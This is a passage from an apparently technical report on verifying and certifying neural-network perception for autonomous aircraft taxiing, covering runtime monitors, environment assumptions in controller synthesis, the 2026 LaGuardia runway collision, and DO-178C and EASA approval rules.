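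That figure is hard to interpret. A second network, trained without pretraining on other images, scored 80% even though its median error was larger, at 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The team notes that if all four sources share a feature, such as clear skies, patterns that respond to it would wrongly count as content.

The runtime monitor gives each image a score based on which patterns are active. Each active pattern can only raise the score, and the monitor rejects the image if too few are active. In one version, 34 of the 512 patterns were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a suitable image scored higher than an unsuitable one in 96% of random pairs.

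The unsuitable images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the test measured whether the monitor can detect missing corners. Detecting an estimate that is 2 m off on a clearly visible runway would be much harder, because the edges and markings would still activate the patterns.

### Monitors learned from simulated failures

Engineers can also train a monitor on examples of the system failing. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues used VerifAI to build one for TaxiNet. They simulated 500 runs and required the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

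The monitor must warn before the aircraft strays, so the team labelled each moment by what happened later. A moment counted as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps ahead. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label. Their monitor uses conditions such as the time and the weather, and they recommend leaving out the camera image and the network's output, which may be unreliable.

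The first version of the monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, which matches the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand. But the aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks cover a long stretch of the centreline. The second version also received data on skid marks over the previous 10 time steps. It handed control to a simulated human driver on that stretch and returned it to TaxiNet afterwards. A real aircraft would need a map or another sensor for this data.

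Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a monitor on camera images. They computed the backward reachable tube for three runways, at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. They sampled 240,000 images and labelled each by whether the aircraft would leave the runway from that position within 8 seconds. The monitor is a standard image classifier trained to predict this label.

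The monitor was tested at 5 pm, a time it had not been trained on, and the test included two new airports. Recall is the share of dangerous images that the monitor detects. The ranges cover the two sky conditions.

| Airport | In the training data | Recall | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 91.5–92.2% | 95.9–97.0% |
| Atlanta | yes | 95.9–97.4% | 98.0–98.2% |
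| Eielson, Alaska | yes | 93.2–93.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Newark | no | 94.2–96.3% | 96.3–96.7% |
| San Francisco | no | 90.3–90.6% | 89.7–90.6% |

Labels based on the aircraft's path were quite different from labels based on the network's error. From some positions the aircraft stayed on the runway despite large errors, while from others small errors led it off. A monitor that detected every large error would therefore stop some safe runs and miss some dangerous ones.

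When the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s per image. In one test case at Grant County, this cut the share of starting states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. The improvement is probably modest partly because the braking is weak. At the reported 25 images a second, the aircraft slows at only 0.25 m/s², so it would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop.

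The monitor's mistakes clustered near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where two almost identical images can have opposite labels. An early warning would help most in these same states.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the network is wrong in one image in 1,000. A monitor detects 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good images. In 100,000 images, the results would be:

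| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Network right | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Of the 1,098 alarms, only 99, or 9%, are real. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of good images, but good images are so much more common than faults that these false alarms far outnumber the real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

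Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain far more faults than normal operation does. If a quarter of the Grant County test images were dangerous, as in the test case above, the published figures imply that over 90% of the monitor's alarms were real. If only one image in 1,000 were dangerous, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 3% to 7% of alarms would be real.

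False alarms reduce availability, the share of time the system can be used. Torfah and colleagues warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms. They still gave missed dangers more weight than false alarms when they trained their own monitor, because a missed danger can take the aircraft off the runway.

Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting reduces false alarms. If 1% of good images caused false alarms independently, three in a row would occur about once in a million images, or roughly every 18 hours at 15 images a second. Waiting for the third alarm would take only a fraction of a second. But false alarms, like the network's errors, tend to come in groups, so the real gain is smaller.

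Engineers can also lower the alarm threshold to detect more faults, but this raises more false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues set their threshold by conformal prediction, using only dangerous images that the monitor had not seen in training. If the next dangerous image comes from the same conditions, it triggers an alarm with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method does not limit false alarms, so even a monitor that rejected every image would meet this guarantee.

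### Proofs and measured rates

Of these monitors, only an independent sensor with a proven error limit can supply the position region that the switching proof needs, and the evidence for the others is weaker.

| Monitor | Support | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | proof that the network's error is below a limit | the sensor's own error limit holds |
| R2U2 rules | exact check of each rule | the rules and thresholds, mostly from simulation, are the right ones |
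| Geometric check | calculated false-alarm rate; detection tested on one kind of fault | errors follow the predicted bell curves |
| Learned monitor with a conformal threshold | minimum probability of detection | new dangerous images resemble the calibration images |
| Learned monitor of Gupta and colleagues | measured recall | operation resembles the tests |
| Internal features | measured AUROC | missing runway corners are representative of real faults |

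Torfah and colleagues use a decision tree that can have a statistical guarantee of being probably right in most cases, given enough simulations that resemble real operation. They do not report its detection rate.

A monitor whose accuracy has been measured but not proven can still be useful alongside a proven one, as long as it can only make the switch to the backup controller happen earlier, not delay it.

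### Errors that the network and the monitor share

Adding a monitor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the network. Suppose again that the network is wrong in one image in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of faults. If the misses are independent of what caused the fault, one image in 100,000 contains an undetected error. Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor. The rate of undetected errors becomes

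0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about one in 9,200, which is 11 times as many. Improving the monitor's performance on the other faults would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the undetected errors.

Gupta and colleagues found that a single cause could make both TaxiNet and their monitor fail. One test runway had yellow lines that misled TaxiNet, and the monitor often failed to detect the danger because no runway in its training data had yellow lines. They also tried an ensemble of five TaxiNets trained from different starting weights, and treated differences between their outputs as a sign of error. In some positions all five gave the same wrong answer, and in others, near the middle of the runway, their answers differed although the aircraft was safe.

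Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. Low sun can blind a camera but does not affect GPS. But the way engineers combine the sensors can still link their errors. In the Collins Aerospace design, the three position monitors share estimates, so if a misleading runway marking caused errors in both the network and the computer-vision monitor, the error could spread to the other two monitors.

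## Why correct-by-construction design is hard with unknown surroundings and people

The methods so far check or guard an existing controller. In correct-by-construction design, engineers write the specification first, and a program derives a controller that is certain to meet it. The program needs a guarantee G, which is the requirement the controller must satisfy, and an environment assumption A, which limits what the surroundings and the people in them can do. The resulting controller satisfies G whenever A is true.

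For an aircraft alone on a runway, the description of its surroundings, A, mainly covers light and weather. Once there are other vehicles, pilots and air traffic controllers, A also has to cover how people behave, which is hard to describe in a way that is both true and useful.

### A crossing as a game

A synthesis program treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller makes a move, and the environment replies with any move that the assumption A allows. The environment wins if the guarantee G is ever violated.

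As in the reachability analysis of the taxiing loop, the program works backwards from the states that violate G. This time it marks a state only if the environment can force the system from there into a marked state, whatever the controller does. In an unmarked state, the controller has at least one move that keeps the system in unmarked states, and the finished controller is a list of such moves. If the starting state is marked, no controller can satisfy G under that assumption, and the specification is called "unrealizable".

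Suppose the aircraft has to cross a service road. It taxis at 5 m/s and must roll 40 m before its tail is clear, which takes 8 seconds. Its sensors detect a ground vehicle 100 m from the crossing. The guarantee G is that the vehicle does not reach the crossing while the aircraft is on it, and the assumption A is that the vehicle never exceeds w metres per second.

With one second of the crossing left, the vehicle must be at least w metres away. With two seconds left it must be at least 2w away, and at the start 8w. The aircraft may go if 8w ≤ 100, which means w is at most 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). If A allows speeds up to 15 m/s, the vehicle must be at least 120 m away, so the controller waits.

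If A sets no speed limit, waiting is the only provably safe choice, even when the road looks empty, because a vehicle could be just beyond the range of the aircraft's sensors. An aircraft that always waits satisfies G but never crosses. Engineers can rule this out by adding the requirement ◇(the aircraft is across), but without a speed limit, no controller can satisfy both that requirement and G.

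| What might arrive | Highest speed assumed | Clear distance needed for 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person running | 8 m/s | 64 m |
| Vehicle that keeps to the limit | 12.5 m/s | 100 m |
| Vehicle limited only by its engine | 30 m/s | 240 m |
| Jet landing at 133 knots | 68.4 m/s | 547 m |

Assuming the worst is affordable for people on foot, but for fast traffic it requires sensors with a very long range.

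### When the assumption is false

The program proves the statement "A implies G". In logic, this statement is true whenever A is false, whether or not G is true.

If the vehicle drives at 15 m/s, above the 12.5 m/s limit in A, it reaches the crossing after 6.7 seconds, when the aircraft still has to move 6.7 m to clear it. The two collide, but the proof remains valid because it doesn't cover speeds above the limit. Even at 12.6 m/s, the vehicle arrives while the last 30 cm of the tail is still in its path.

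If the specification is careless, the controller can even satisfy it by making A false. Suppose A includes the condition that no vehicle ever comes within 10 m of the aircraft. The controller could drive the aircraft up to a parked truck, and "A implies G" would then be true whatever it did next. One way to prevent this is to write assumptions only about things the aircraft cannot influence, but it can influence how nearby drivers behave.

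### The Verified AI argument

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) why A, the assumptions about the environment, is much harder to write for AI systems than for earlier successes of formal verification, such as device drivers. A device driver is a program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. The hardware can affect the driver only through a well-defined interface, so engineers can list everything that might happen there. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

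Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, distinguishes three degrees of ignorance. The crossing can illustrate each of them.

| What is unknown | In the crossing |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Engineers know that the vehicle accelerates steadily up to a top speed, but not how fast it accelerates or what the top speed is |
| Dynamics | They know that there is one vehicle, but not how its driver will behave |
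| Variables | They do not know what else may turn up, such as a second vehicle or a person on foot |

Measurements can narrow down unknown parameters. Seshia regards unknown dynamics and variables as much harder.

When designers do not know how the surroundings will behave, they usually overapproximate, using a model that covers every real behavior and possibly some that never occur. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect such a model of traffic to produce so many false reports of failure that verification becomes useless in practice. In the crossing with no speed limit, for example, the model always contains some vehicle fast enough to cause a collision. A narrower model gives more useful answers but may leave out something that people really do.

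The third difficulty is human behaviour, which varies from person to person and from day to day. Models of it learned from data are only as good as the data and the features their designers chose.

Seshia and colleagues conclude that in many situations, such as self-driving cars, it will be "difficult, if not impossible" to synthesise correct-by-construction AI systems. Their reasons are that verification is mostly undecidable and that the environment is hard to model. As explained earlier, undecidability is not the obstacle over a few seconds of motion, but the modelling problem remains even with unlimited computing power. Their conclusion is a judgement about the field, not a theorem, so there may be exceptions where the surroundings are simple enough. Elsewhere, they recommend combining design-time proofs with runtime assurance, such as the Simplex architecture.

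### Four assumptions that failed at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The accident is a good test of the assumptions a designer might make about an airport, although the report doesn't mention any neural network and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

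| Plausible assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Controllers never clear two users onto the same stretch of runway at once | The controller cleared the jet to land and, two minutes later, cleared the truck to cross in front of it |
| Vehicles stop at red lights | The truck drove on while the red runway entrance lights were lit |
| The surveillance system tracks every vehicle | The system showed seven emergency vehicles as two radar targets, and raised no alarm |
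| Vehicles stay below 12.5 m/s | The truck entered the runway at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) |

The truck was leading a convoy to an emergency at a terminal. None of the vehicles had a transponder, a radio device that reports a vehicle's identity and position. They were also so close together that their radar signals kept merging. The system therefore could not track the truck well enough to predict a collision. The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had recommended such transponders in May 2025.

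The same type of system worked at New York's JFK airport in 2023, when an airliner crossed a runway while another was taking off from it. According to the NTSB, the system alerted the controller, who cancelled the take-off clearance five seconds later. The departing jet had reached 121 mph and braked in time.

The red lights also depend on the assumption that vehicles are waiting at the line. By design, they go out 2 to 3 seconds before a landing aircraft reaches the crossing. That does little harm if vehicles are stopped, but a truck already moving at 30 mph covers about 40 m in three seconds. At LaGuardia, the lights went out at about the moment the truck reached the edge of the runway. In WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026), former airline pilot John Cox says the truck should never have entered while the lights were on, even with a clearance.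 Another safety expert, Jeff Guzzetti, says they may have been hard to see on the wet pavement in the dark.

The failures had a shared cause, as failures of a network and its monitor can. The emergency brought the convoy to the runway, bunched the vehicles together and occupied one of the two controllers on duty.

### How often people deviate

Statistics on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without authorisation or at the wrong time, give a rough idea of how often such assumptions fail. Ryan (2026), in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, reports 1,758 incursions in the United States in fiscal year 2024. Nearly 62% of them, or about three a day, were pilot deviations, in which a pilot broke a rule or an instruction. Such deviations are rare compared with the number of flights, but the assumption that pilots always follow their instructions still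 fails somewhere in the country every day.

The FAA counted more than 1,600 incursions for 2025, about 1% fewer than the year before, but 44% more in the two most serious categories. Those categories had only nine events in fiscal 2024, so the increase would be about four, which could easily be chance. Ryan notes that the FAA did not say whether its 2025 figures refer to the fiscal or the calendar year.

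Incursion reports are a poor basis for a model of human behaviour. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that limited data on causes made it difficult to analyse incursions across airports. A designer needs to know why people deviate, because a pilot who misheard an instruction will behave differently from one who is lost.

### Modelling the people

There are three common ways to put people into an environment assumption, and each gives a different answer at the crossing.

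A worst-case model allows everything that is physically possible. It makes no assumptions about how drivers think, so it covers confused, distracted and even malicious ones. But it requires the long clear distance in the earlier table, and the aircraft will often wait for vehicles that were going to stop.

Assuming instead that a vehicle will keep its present speed can overestimate how long it will take to reach the runway. At 23:37:11, the truck at LaGuardia was about 125 m from the runway and moving at 10 knots (5.1 m/s). At that speed it would have arrived in 24 seconds, but it accelerated and arrived in 11.

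An approximately rational model assumes that people usually choose what is best for them, but make mistakes. A common version gives each possible action a a reward R(a), and sets its probability to

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / Σ e^(βR(b))

where the sum covers all the available actions b. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the action with the highest reward.

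Suppose a driver can either give way, which delays them by 8 seconds and has a reward of −8, or drive on, which has a reward of −20 because of the danger. With β = 0.5, the probability that they drive on is 1 / (1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on the driver's situation.

| Driver | Reward for giving way | Reward for driving on | Probability of driving on |
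|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the aircraft, no hurry | −8 | −20 | 0.25% |
| Sees the aircraft, but each second counts three times as much because of an emergency | −24 | −20 | 88% |
| Has not seen the aircraft | −8 | 0 | 98% |

The model is useful only if the designer knows which rewards apply. Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards from recorded behaviour instead of inventing them. Seshia and colleagues warn that the result still depends on which features the designer included. If "responding to an emergency" is not one of them, more data will not help the method distinguish a fire truck from an ordinary van.

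A learned model with uncertainty ranges estimates probabilities from recorded frequencies and uses the ranges to allow for the limited number of observations. Suppose 4 of 200 recorded drivers failed to give way. The measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 5%. Over ten crossings, the probability that at least one driver fails to give way is then between about 5% and 40%. Seshia and colleagues recommend using a convex Markov decision process, in which the controller chooses actions and the probabilities of what follows lie within ranges. The verifier computes the worst case within those ranges. The proof assumes that the ranges contain the true values and that future drivers resemble the recorded ones.

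| Model of people | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Only physical limits | The aircraft waits too often, or forever |
| Approximately rational | The designer knows what people want and what they have noticed | Unusual motives or inattention |
| Learned, with ranges | New people behave like those in the data | Rare situations, or a change in behaviour |

The best way to model people near the aircraft depends on their role. Ground crew on foot move slowly enough for a worst-case model. Pilots and air traffic controllers follow written procedures, so a designer can model them as following the rules with occasional errors, if there are enough data to estimate how often those errors occur. Drivers are the hardest group to model, because their vehicles are fast enough that a worst-case model would greatly restrict the aircraft's movement, and how much they hurry depends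 on the job they are doing.

### People who react to the aircraft

A fixed model can be accurate when engineers build it and become wrong because of the controller they then design. Suppose they record how drivers behave around aircraft with human pilots, and find that 98% give way. They design an automated aircraft that stops whenever a vehicle does not give way. After a few weeks, drivers notice that this aircraft always stops, and half of them no longer give way. The model assumed that at most 5% would fail to do so.

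Recording new data doesn't fully solve the problem, because engineers would use it to design a new controller, perhaps a less cautious one, and drivers would adapt again. The controller and the drivers' behaviour may eventually stabilise, but the proof covers only the behaviour in the model, not the weeks when drivers are still adapting.

A worst-case model already includes every possible reaction, so it avoids this difficulty. An approximately rational model can also include reactions, but the designer then has to know what drivers believe the aircraft will do. Seshia and colleagues want engineers to gather data actively and keep updating their models during operation. They had earlier built driver models for verification and control from experiments with people in driving simulators. But if a model changes during operation, engineers have to repeat the proof or show in advance that it covers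 every permitted update.

### Handing over to a supervisor

When an assumption fails, a system can hand control to a person. This adds the assumption that the person will notice the warning, understand it and act correctly in time.

A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to respond cannot intervene in time once the aircraft has started across, because the crossing takes only 8 seconds. The supervisor can only help decide whether to start. A vehicle at 12.5 m/s covers 125 m during those 10 seconds and must still be 100 m away when the aircraft sets off, so the system would have to detect it at 225 m instead of 100 m.

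The controller at LaGuardia, who had about 18 years of experience, was in a similar position to such a supervisor. According to the NTSB, he cleared the truck to cross at 23:37:04. Shortly after 23:37:12, he told it to stop. The truck passed the hold line at 24 mph at 23:37:17, when ordinary braking would probably still have stopped it before the runway. The controller repeated the instruction at 23:37:20, when the truck was just over 30 m from the runway. The collision followed about four seconds later.

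He had noticed the danger in time, but his warning did not get through. A crew member in the truck recalled hearing "stop stop stop" without knowing who it was for. The crew member understood only when he heard the truck's name, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. A model of the supervisor that included only a reaction time would not have accounted for this misunderstanding.

An automated system is most likely to signal for help in unusual situations, which is also when its supervisor is likely to be busiest. The controller was giving instructions on two radio frequencies while his colleague dealt with the emergency. WTOP News reports that flight delays had pushed traffic after 10 pm to more than double the scheduled level.

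### Deriving the assumptions from the system

Engineers usually write the environment assumption A by hand and then derive the controller. In introspective environment modelling, a program finds the assumption by analysing the system. Seshia asks for the weakest sufficient assumption, which rules out as few environments as possible. The system must also be able to check the assumption during operation with little computation, and detect a violation early enough to respond.

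Seshia works through an example by hand in which a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s beside a lane of slow cars, any of which might pull out. The self-driving car can stop within 40 m, so only the two nearest cars matter. Seshia concludes that it is safe for now if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. The self-driving car's laser scanner can measure both speeds, and the system rechecks the condition every few milliseconds.

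The calculation allows the car 2 seconds to stop, but a car that brakes steadily from 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop in 40 m, because its average speed is 10 m/s. That gives the others more time to drift into its lane, so the limits should be lower. Seshia himself calls the manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to replace it.

One such algorithm uses the game described earlier. In Seshia's example, a car has to keep the car in front in sight, but a third car can pull in between and block the view. No controller can prevent this, so the specification is unrealizable. The program then does the following:

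1. It builds a graph of all the ways in which the environment can force a violation.
2. It looks for a set of environment moves whose removal cuts every path from the start to a violation.
3. It accepts only cuts that lie at least T steps before the violation, so that the driver has T steps to take over.
4. It gives each move a penalty for disturbing the driver unnecessarily, and picks the cut with the lowest total.

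Each move in the cut becomes an assumption of the form "from this position, the other cars do not move there". For T = 1, the program found three such moves. If another driver makes one of them, the system alerts its own driver at least one step before it can lose sight of the car in front. A larger T gives the driver longer to respond, but it may also trigger alarms in many situations that would have turned out well.

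This is better than relying on an assumption that nobody checks, but Seshia notes that the algorithm does not scale to large problems, works only where dividing the road into squares makes sense, and uses a very simple model of the sensors.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, build monitors from a specification and a model of what the system is assumed to encounter. The monitors can check whether the system meets its specification and whether those assumptions still hold.

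The check helps only while the system has a safe alternative. Suppose the edge of the service road is 15 m ahead when the aircraft commits to the crossing. With the brakes from the runtime assurance example, it needs 11.25 m to stop. If the monitor detects within the first 0.75 seconds that the vehicle is speeding, the aircraft can still stop before the road. After that, it can only carry on and perhaps speed up, so the guarantee depends on the driver for the remaining 7.25 seconds.

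The check also depends on sensors. No system can verify that it will avoid every object, because it has no information about some of them. Seshia replaces this requirement with one that covers only the objects the system's sensors detect, over a short period. This is sound only if the sensors detect everything that could cause a collision in that time. His example assumes a perfect laser scanner with a range of 300 m. At LaGuardia, the equivalent assumption failed because the surveillance system could not distinguish the vehicles from one another.

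This turns the problem of unknown variables into one of modelling sensors. Seshia considers that easier because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. This is plausible for a laser scanner, which measures distances directly. It is less convincing for a camera with a neural network, because its errors depend on the scene and the perception monitors described earlier detect only some of them.

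### Rules about responsibility

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets rules for everyone on the road instead of predicting what people will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it for self-driving cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It gives formulas for principles such as keeping a safe distance and not forcing one's right of way. No collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. If someone breaks them, a car that follows RSS may still be in a collision, but it will not have caused it.

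The rule for following another vehicle shows how this works. Let v be the speed of the vehicle behind, T its response time and b the braking rate it can guarantee. Let u be the speed of the vehicle in front and B the hardest it is likely to brake. If the vehicle behind does not accelerate during its response time, the minimum distance is

d = vT + v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

For two aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with T = 1 s, b = 2 m/s² and B = 3 m/s², this gives 5 + 6.25 − 4.17 = 7.1 m. If the front aircraft hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the required distance is 11.25 m. RSS allows this risk because the values of T, b and B define what counts as reasonable behaviour. Regulators and manufacturers can debate these three values more easily than a model of how people think.

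The approach suits airports in some ways, since pilots and drivers already follow strict rules about who may go where. But it guarantees only that the automated vehicle is not to blame. At LaGuardia, the jet had clearance to land and the truck had clearance to cross, so a right-of-way rule would have needed to determine which had priority. Knowing that would still not have helped the jet, whose main wheels touched down at 128 knots about seven seconds before the collision.

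### Surroundings that engineers do know

Correct-by-construction methods work much better for parts of the task with fixed surroundings, such as choosing a taxi route. Air traffic controllers give pilots a list of taxiway names, and the pilots have to work out the path. For *Verification of an Airport Taxiway Path-Finding Algorithm*, He, Du and colleagues wrote a program that does this and proved it correct with Coq, a tool that checks mathematical proofs. The program and its proofs come to 2,400 lines.

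The program treats the airport as a graph, with intersections as points and stretches of taxiway as connections. This graph does not record where the aircraft came from, so a route could include a U-turn. The program therefore builds a second graph in which each point stands for an intersection together with the previous one. "At AC, coming from BC" and "at AC, coming from AB" are then different points, and the program leaves out the connection that would take the aircraft straight back.

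The team proved five properties of every path that the program returns:

- It starts at the correct place.
- It ends at the correct place.
- It uses only taxiways that are on the map.
- Each stretch begins where the previous one ended.
- It follows the controller's list of taxiways in order.

They also ran the program on maps of three airports in Michigan, including Detroit's international airport. The proof holds for any map, so it does not depend on these tests.

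The team did not prove that the program finds every correct path. The program is supposed to reject ambiguous instructions, which allow more than one path, so if it missed one of two possible paths, it would wrongly treat the instruction as clear. The verified version also does not remove turns that are too tight for large aircraft, although the team expects the proof to hold if a filter for them is added.

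The proof is possible because a map does not move or react, but the proof covers only the map. A route across an active runway satisfies all five properties if the air traffic controller's instruction includes it, so a verified program would have accepted the fire truck's route at LaGuardia.

The painted markings at an airport are another fixed part of the surroundings. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings, to work out a camera's position and orientation. They calculate their image model from the camera's focal length and resolution and the object's corner points, whereas the generators for the taxiing loop learned from pictures. The model has the structure of a neural network, so they can use it both to train a position estimator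 and to prove a limit on the estimator's error.

If the focal length is 500 pixels, a sign 1 m wide looks 500 / 10 = 50 pixels wide from 10 m away. One pixel less corresponds to 10.2 m, so the picture determines the distance to within about 20 cm. From 50 m, the sign is 10 pixels wide, and one pixel less corresponds to 55.6 m. No estimator could reliably distinguish the distances in between using only the width.

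The guarantee therefore applies only within a limited range of positions. All positions that produce the same picture must lie close together, so Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude orientations in which a symmetrical object looks the same from very different directions. The whole object must also be visible, and the black-and-white picture may differ from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels. Using a real camera and a traffic sign, the team reports errors within the proved limit.

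The perception contracts described earlier need this kind of error limit and usually lack it. An engineer can understand the conditions under which the limit holds, although worn paint or a shadow could still violate them by changing too many pixels. But the method requires the shape of the object in advance. It can locate an aircraft relative to a runway marking but cannot predict what a driver near that marking will do.

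### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI in general. An AI system should come with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Supporters hope that AI tools will make it much easier to build the models and find the proofs. Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world, and that nobody can measure the world in enough detail to ensure that the two match. The crossing supports part of this objection, since a faster verifier would still rely on somebody's claim that vehicles never exceed 12.5 m/s. But the objection is weaker where people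 can restrict the world to match the model, for instance by installing speed limiters in the vehicles or closing the road while an aircraft crosses.

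## What aviation regulators ask for as evidence

Before an aircraft maker can use a neural network in an airliner, it has to convince a regulator that the aircraft will be safe. The regulator is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both built their approval methods around conventional software, in which every line of code is there because a requirement calls for it.

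### How conventional software gets approved

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. An international committee wrote it, and the FAA and EASA both accept it. Developers who follow it work through a prescribed process and keep records that the regulator can inspect, but they do not prove their software correct.

Suppose an emergency brake has to act when the aircraft is more than 4.4 m from the centreline and still moving. The team then does the following:

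1. Engineers write this down as a requirement and link it to the aircraft's requirement to stay on the pavement.
2. They break it down into detailed requirements, such as how often to check the position.
3. Programmers write the code and link each part of it to a detailed requirement.
4. Reviewers check each stage against the one before.
5. Testers derive tests from the requirements and run them.
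6. A tool records which parts of the code the tests executed.

Step 6 measures structural coverage. If the tests never execute some part of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

Testing has to be more thorough where a failure could do more harm. The brake's code contains the decision "if d > 4.4 and v > 0, brake". One test in which the brake acts executes every statement. Testing the decision as both true and false takes two tests. For the most critical software, testers also have to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the first holds, and one in which only the second holds.

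| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | each condition on its own |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | each decision both ways |
| Major | much higher workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | every statement |
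| Minor | slightly higher workload | 10⁻³ | D | none |

These probabilities are for large airliners, and lighter aircraft have less strict targets. Each one applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all braking, rather than to a single component. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will break, but they do not give software a failure probability because a software error is present from the start in every copy. Instead, the severity of the failure condition determines the software's assurance level, which sets how strict the development process has to be.

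Testing alone could not show that a system meets the strictest target, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/p rule, that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Valentin and colleagues put the world's commercial flights at roughly forty million a year. At two hours each, all those flights together would take about 37 years to accumulate that many hours.

### Where a trained network does not fit

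The taxiing aircraft's steering law would pass this process easily because it is a single formula that an engineer chose. The perception network causes difficulties at almost every step. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list the difficulties from the viewpoint of three aerospace manufacturers.

Engineers can write a requirement such as "estimate the CTE to within 0.8 m", but they cannot break it down into detailed requirements for the code. The training images take the place of those requirements, so a gap in the images amounts to a missing requirement. Cofer points out that tracing also fails, because neither a network's weights nor its lines of code represent design choices that engineers could link to a requirement.

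Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network because the software multiplies and adds in the same order for every picture. A single test can execute all of the code, even if the resulting estimate is 5 m wrong. Full coverage would not have revealed that the training pictures for Gupta and colleagues' monitor contained no yellow runway lines.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a development process for networks that covers the data and the training as well as the finished software. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers have to show, among other things, that:

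- the training and test data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled for the intended conditions
- the network performs well on independent test data
- its performance on new inputs will stay within a stated numerical limit
- converting it for the onboard computer has not made it worse

The limit for new inputs is the hardest of these to establish for a camera. If Boeing's 11,108 test pictures were independent, the inequality used in *SAVER* would place the true share of correct headings within about 1.9 percentage points of the measured share, with 99.9% confidence. But this margin is of little use unless the ODD also specifies lighting, because the network was far less accurate on dark pictures than on bright ones.

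Developers have to define the operational design domain (ODD), show that their data represent it, and plan how to detect when the system leaves it. According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance covers monitoring of the network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. For taxiing, a clock and a light sensor could check some of the input conditions, and an error margin would help to check the output. Valentin and colleagues' work on internal features addresses monitoring of the internal representation, for which engineers have the fewest methods.

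EASA also sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they do without a person, as described in its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers automated information processing with no link to decisions. Any of the other three could apply to a taxiing network, depending on its use.

| Use of the taxiing network | AI level |
|---|---|
| Shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the line | 1, assistance |
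| Steers while a pilot supervises | 2, cooperation or collaboration |
| Steers with little or no human intervention | 3, advanced automation |

Developers have to assess severity separately from AI level, because even a system with a low AI level, such as a display that misleads a pilot in fog, could contribute to a serious accident. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training and alerts, and a workable way for that person to take over.

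Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as currently accepting only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items and are trained before operation on labelled examples. TaxiNet meets the training condition, but if a steering error could by itself cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the network would normally need level A or B and so would be excluded.

### The European rules so far

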